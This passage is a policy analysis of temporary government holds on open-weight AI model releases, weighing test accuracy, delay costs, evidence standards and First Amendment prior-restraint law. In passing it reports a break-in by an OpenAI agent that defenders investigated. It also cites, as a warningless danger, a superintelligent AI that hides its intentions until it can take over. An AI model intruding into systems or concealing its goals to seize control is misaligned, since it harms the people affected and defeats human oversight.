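Waiting is better by $0.6 billion, because the information gained is worth $1 billion in expected harm prevented and the delay costs $0.4 billion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls the value of information gained by delaying an irreversible decision "quasi-option value".

If the enforcer learned nothing in the two months, it would lose $0.4 billion and make the same decision as before. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* states more generally that delay is better only if we expect to know more later or expect the action itself to become more beneficial. A hold could meet the second condition without any testing if defenders used the time to fix their systems.

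The case for waiting is also better when the main worry is something testers can measure before release. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed people would learn about the consequences of developing land over time, whether or not they developed it. That assumption holds for a model's hacking ability, which testers can measure without publishing the model. But nobody can find out in a laboratory how many criminals would bother to use the model, or what outside researchers would discover in its weights.

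### A two-month hold with imperfect tests

Real tests make mistakes in both directions. Suppose the hold still costs $0.2 billion a month for two months, but the tests catch only 70% of dangerous models and wrongly block 5% of safe ones. As before, a dangerous release costs $50 billion and a safe model is worth $2 billion. All these numbers are invented. If a share p of such models is dangerous, the hold prevents harm worth, on average,

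p × 0.7 × 50

billion dollars per model, and costs

2 × 0.2 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 2

Holding models is worth the cost if more than about 1.4% of them, or one in 70, are dangerous. If 2% are, the hold prevents $0.7 billion of harm and costs about $0.5 billion. If 1% are, it prevents $0.35 billion of harm at about the same cost, so the enforcer should allow their release.

| Case | Harm prevented per model | Cost per model | Does the hold pay? |
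|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of models dangerous | $0.70 billion | $0.50 billion | Yes |
| 1% dangerous | $0.35 billion | $0.50 billion | No |
| 2% dangerous, tests catch only 35% | $0.35 billion | $0.50 billion | No |
| 2% dangerous, tests block 20% of safe models | $0.70 billion | $0.79 billion | No |
| 1% dangerous, but a disaster costs $500 billion | $3.50 billion | $0.50 billion | Yes |

Delay accounts for $0.4 billion of the $0.5 billion cost because it affects every model, while wrongful blocking affects only a few. A shorter test might therefore do better. If a one-week check caught only 40% of dangerous models, with the same rate of false alarms, it would be worth its cost whenever more than about 0.7% of models were dangerous. The two-month hold would be the better choice only if more than about 2.4% were dangerous. The British and American institutes needed roughly a week for their preliminary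 report on Kimi K3. An enforcer could run a similar check on every leading model and hold back only those with worrying results.

Nobody knows the real value of p. No open model has yet caused a $50 billion disaster, but if 2% of models were dangerous, there would still be a 55% chance of 30 releases without a disaster (0.98^30 ≈ 0.55). Past models were also weaker. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn against treating the absence of a catastrophe as evidence of safety. That is a little too strong, since 30 safe releases would make a 10% rate quite unlikely, but 30 are too few to distinguish a 1% rate from a 2% rate.

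The size of the worst case matters even more. If a disaster would cost $500 billion, as a pandemic easily could, the hold is worth its cost once about one model in 700 is dangerous. People who disagree about holds may just be imagining disasters of different sizes.

### Losses that a later release does not restore

Some of the losses from holding back a safe model could outlast the hold, but the calculation treats them all as temporary.

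Researchers would lose time with a model if its release were stopped early. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, set out the arguments for and against restrictions in *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NTIA warns that limits on publication could slow AI safety research, because outsiders need the weights to study how a model works. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that people also use open models for legitimate work with sensitive data and for authorised security testing.

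Defenders might need a model in an emergency while its release is on hold. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agent, leading American closed models refused to process the evidence because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, The Next Web reports. Z.ai had published the model's weights in mid-June, so a two-month hold would have kept them from Hugging Face until August. Hugging Face might have used Z.ai's hosted service instead, but it would have had to send the details of the break-in to another company.

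A delay can also help companies that are already ahead. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro 100 days after K3's weights came out. If the enforcer had held K3 for two months and K3.1 Pro had still arrived on schedule, K3 would have been Moonshot's best open model for only about 40 days. A large company could survive that, but a start-up counting on one release to attract customers might not. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics such as the Trump adviser David Sacks argue that safety rules for open models could amount to regulatory capture that protects the biggest companies from competition.

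Finally, developers and users may switch to other models and not come back. NTIA warned that restrictions could push investment and talent into more permissive countries. The Next Web reports that when Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 just after the American government had forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, Z.ai cited the withdrawal as proof that customers couldn't rely on American models, and its shares rose 33%. This shows how a competitor can profit from a sudden restriction, but Fable 5 was a hosted model, so it doesn't show what would happen if open weights were held back. Techdirt (2026) argues that if a generation of programmers builds on open models such as Kimi or Qwen, those models could become basic infrastructure, as Linux did for the internet, and an American model released later would struggle to replace them.

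If these lasting losses added $0.3 billion to the average cost of a hold, the break-even point would rise from 1.4% to about 2.3%, and a hold would no longer be worth its cost in the case where 2% of models are dangerous. An enforcer can avoid some of the losses by allowing hosted access during the test and giving selected researchers the weights, though each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. It has less control over where developers go. That problem would be especially severe under an American rule, because the leading open models are Chinese and would keep coming out while American ones were on hold.

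### Abilities that users add after the test

A test before release can also fail to show how a model will behave once users retrain it or connect it to new tools. Özcan and colleagues note that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and that standard tests often miss the change.

The 70% catch rate therefore has to cover everything the model could do over its lifetime, not just on release day. Suppose half of the models that eventually cause a disaster become dangerous only because of later changes, and the tests catch none of these. Tests that catch 70% of the others then catch 35% overall. In the example where 2% of models are dangerous, the hold is worthwhile only if the tests catch at least about half of them, so a 35% catch rate is too low.

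Even testers who retrain the model themselves have only weeks to find what its users could do with it over years. The enforcer could therefore block any model that comes close to a dangerous level. That would catch more of the models that users later make dangerous, but also block more safe ones. Blocking 20% of safe models instead of 5% would add about $0.3 billion to the cost in the example, so the wider margin would have to catch many more dangerous models to be worthwhile.

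### How much evidence to require

In July 2024, NTIA advised the government to monitor open models for evidence of danger instead of restricting them immediately. It argued that monitoring would give officials time to hire experts and learn which risks were real. This was reasonable because open models were much weaker then and the government could still restrict later ones. But monitoring alone cannot stop a dangerous model from being released in the meantime.

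Two years later, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter led by Nvidia, took a similar position about much more powerful models. It concedes that modified copies are "difficult to trace or reverse". It argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that many independent teams can find and repair weaknesses that would stay hidden in a closed model. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". By 2 August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

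Many of the signatories would profit from more open models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia, for example, benefits from any model that creates demand for its chips. The signatories' argument about defence is still a good one for hacking, where a defender can often repair a flaw within days. Their demand for demonstrated harm is harder to accept, because by the time a published model has caused harm, the people misusing it have their own copies.

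Anthropic didn't sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a statement on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open models, and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He instead wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

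Amodei also rejected the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he feared that a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years. He wanted tests to settle such questions, but although tests could show whether a model can help make the virus, they could not show how fast a country could vaccinate its population.

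Techdirt found Amodei's position self-serving. It argued that if tests catch dangerous abilities however a model acquired them, a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only holds back cheaper competitors. The objection is fair if the aim is to prevent misuse. But Amodei wanted the crackdown mainly to stop authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States in military and surveillance technology. Someone can reject that goal, but testing models before release wouldn't achieve it.

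Techdirt's criticism of mandatory testing is more relevant to a hold on release. Techdirt warned that the tests could become expensive box-checking that only the largest companies can afford, and that attempts to vet technologies in advance have tended to work badly. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, which would address part of this criticism. The exemption wouldn't help a small company whose model is capable enough to need testing, although the government could pay for the tests.

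Techdirt also cited the history of open-source software, in which making code public has often led to faster repairs. The comparison works for accidental flaws, which users want fixed, but not for deliberate misuse, because a criminal who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want to install a repaired version.

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, argues on dri.es for allowing publication by default. Before blocking a model, a government would need clear evidence on two points:

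1. The release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do.
2. Blocking the release would meaningfully reduce that danger, and not just move access to another country or channel.

Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes ordinary fraud. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met this standard, but he thought one eventually would.

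The second condition is easy to overlook. If there were a 50% chance that another developer would soon publish an equally dangerous model, the hold in the example would prevent only half as much harm on average. If 2% of models were dangerous, it would prevent $0.35 billion in harm, which is less than the hold costs. To justify the hold, the enforcer would then have to rely on what defenders could do with the extra weeks.

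Buytaert's first condition is a sensible standard for blocking a model permanently, but it is too strict for a temporary hold. In the example, a hold is worthwhile even when the chance of danger is only 2%, which falls well short of clear evidence. Often the purpose of a hold is to find the evidence Buytaert asks for, so a government that needed it in advance could never start looking. It would make more sense to require only reasonable suspicion for a short hold and much stronger evidence for a long one.

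Supporters of binding review would put the burden of proof on the developer. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be controlled, with different levels of access for different levels of risk. If the tests were inconclusive, this rule would keep the model private, whereas Buytaert's would allow its release. Tests of new abilities are often inconclusive, so the choice of default could matter more than the choice of tests. The developer's burden is easier to justify for a model that might help cause a pandemic than for one that might help with fraud.

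*The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* argues that requiring permission before the release of very capable models could be right if the government did it properly, but predicts that by default it won't. The Trump administration avoided building an orderly system for these decisions, then began making them anyway. In the example, poor review might block more safe models, catch fewer dangerous ones or lengthen the queue, and any of these could mean that an otherwise worthwhile hold is no longer justified.

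### Waiting for a small disaster first

*Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026) makes a political case against acting early. Its author expects open models to become a serious problem but thinks that voters and politicians strongly prefer reacting to disasters over preparing for them. On this view, campaigners who demand a ban now would use up all their influence and lose, whereas governments would act without much persuasion after the first major wave of AI-assisted hacking. The author would therefore reserve early action for dangers that give no warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over.

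For biological attacks, the essay's argument relies on the danger increasing gradually. Most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median attack by a non-state group kills nobody. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and an attack at the earlier stage would frighten governments into acting. The essay acknowledges the strongest objection, that attacks are so rare and AI is improving so fast that none might happen between those two stages.

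The force of that objection depends on how often people attack. Suppose attempts happen at random, on average once every five years, and AI takes two years to go from doubling their effectiveness to multiplying it by a thousand. The chance of no attempt in that period is

e^(−2/5) ≈ 67%

so the warning would probably never come. The essay's author thinks AI would also make attempts more frequent. With one attempt a year, the chance of no warning falls to about 14%, which is still uncomfortably high for a danger on this scale.

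Even a timely warning would come too late for any model published before governments passed a ban. This might be tolerable for hacking, and the essay is probably right that governments would act long before the internet collapsed. For biology, it would be safer to already have a law that lets the government hold back a model as soon as tests find a serious danger.

### Restraint before publication in American law

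American courts are much more suspicious of an order that stops publication in advance than of a penalty afterwards. Under the First Amendment, which protects free speech, they presume that a prior restraint, meaning an official ban or licence requirement that applies before publication, is unconstitutional. A penalty usually follows a trial about something the public has already seen, whereas a licensing system lets an official block speech because of a prediction, or simply by not replying. Lawfare recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, needed the State Department's permission to share an encryption program he had written. The department refused, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the program's source code was speech and the export restriction an unconstitutional prior restraint. Courts are therefore most suspicious of restrictions at the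 stage when they could still keep weights private.

Weights may not count as speech, because people can't read them as they read source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could limit the sharing of dangerous weights because of what they do, since they generally express nothing. But another Lawfare article argues that language models have a strong claim to the fullest First Amendment protection. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question unsettled and proposes that any system for licensing weights include First Amendment protections regardless. Such protections usually include clear standards, a quick decision, prompt access to a judge, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal. They could also limit the harm from a hold. For example, if an office had to decide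 within two months or persuade a judge to give it longer, a staff shortage alone couldn't delay a safe model for a year.
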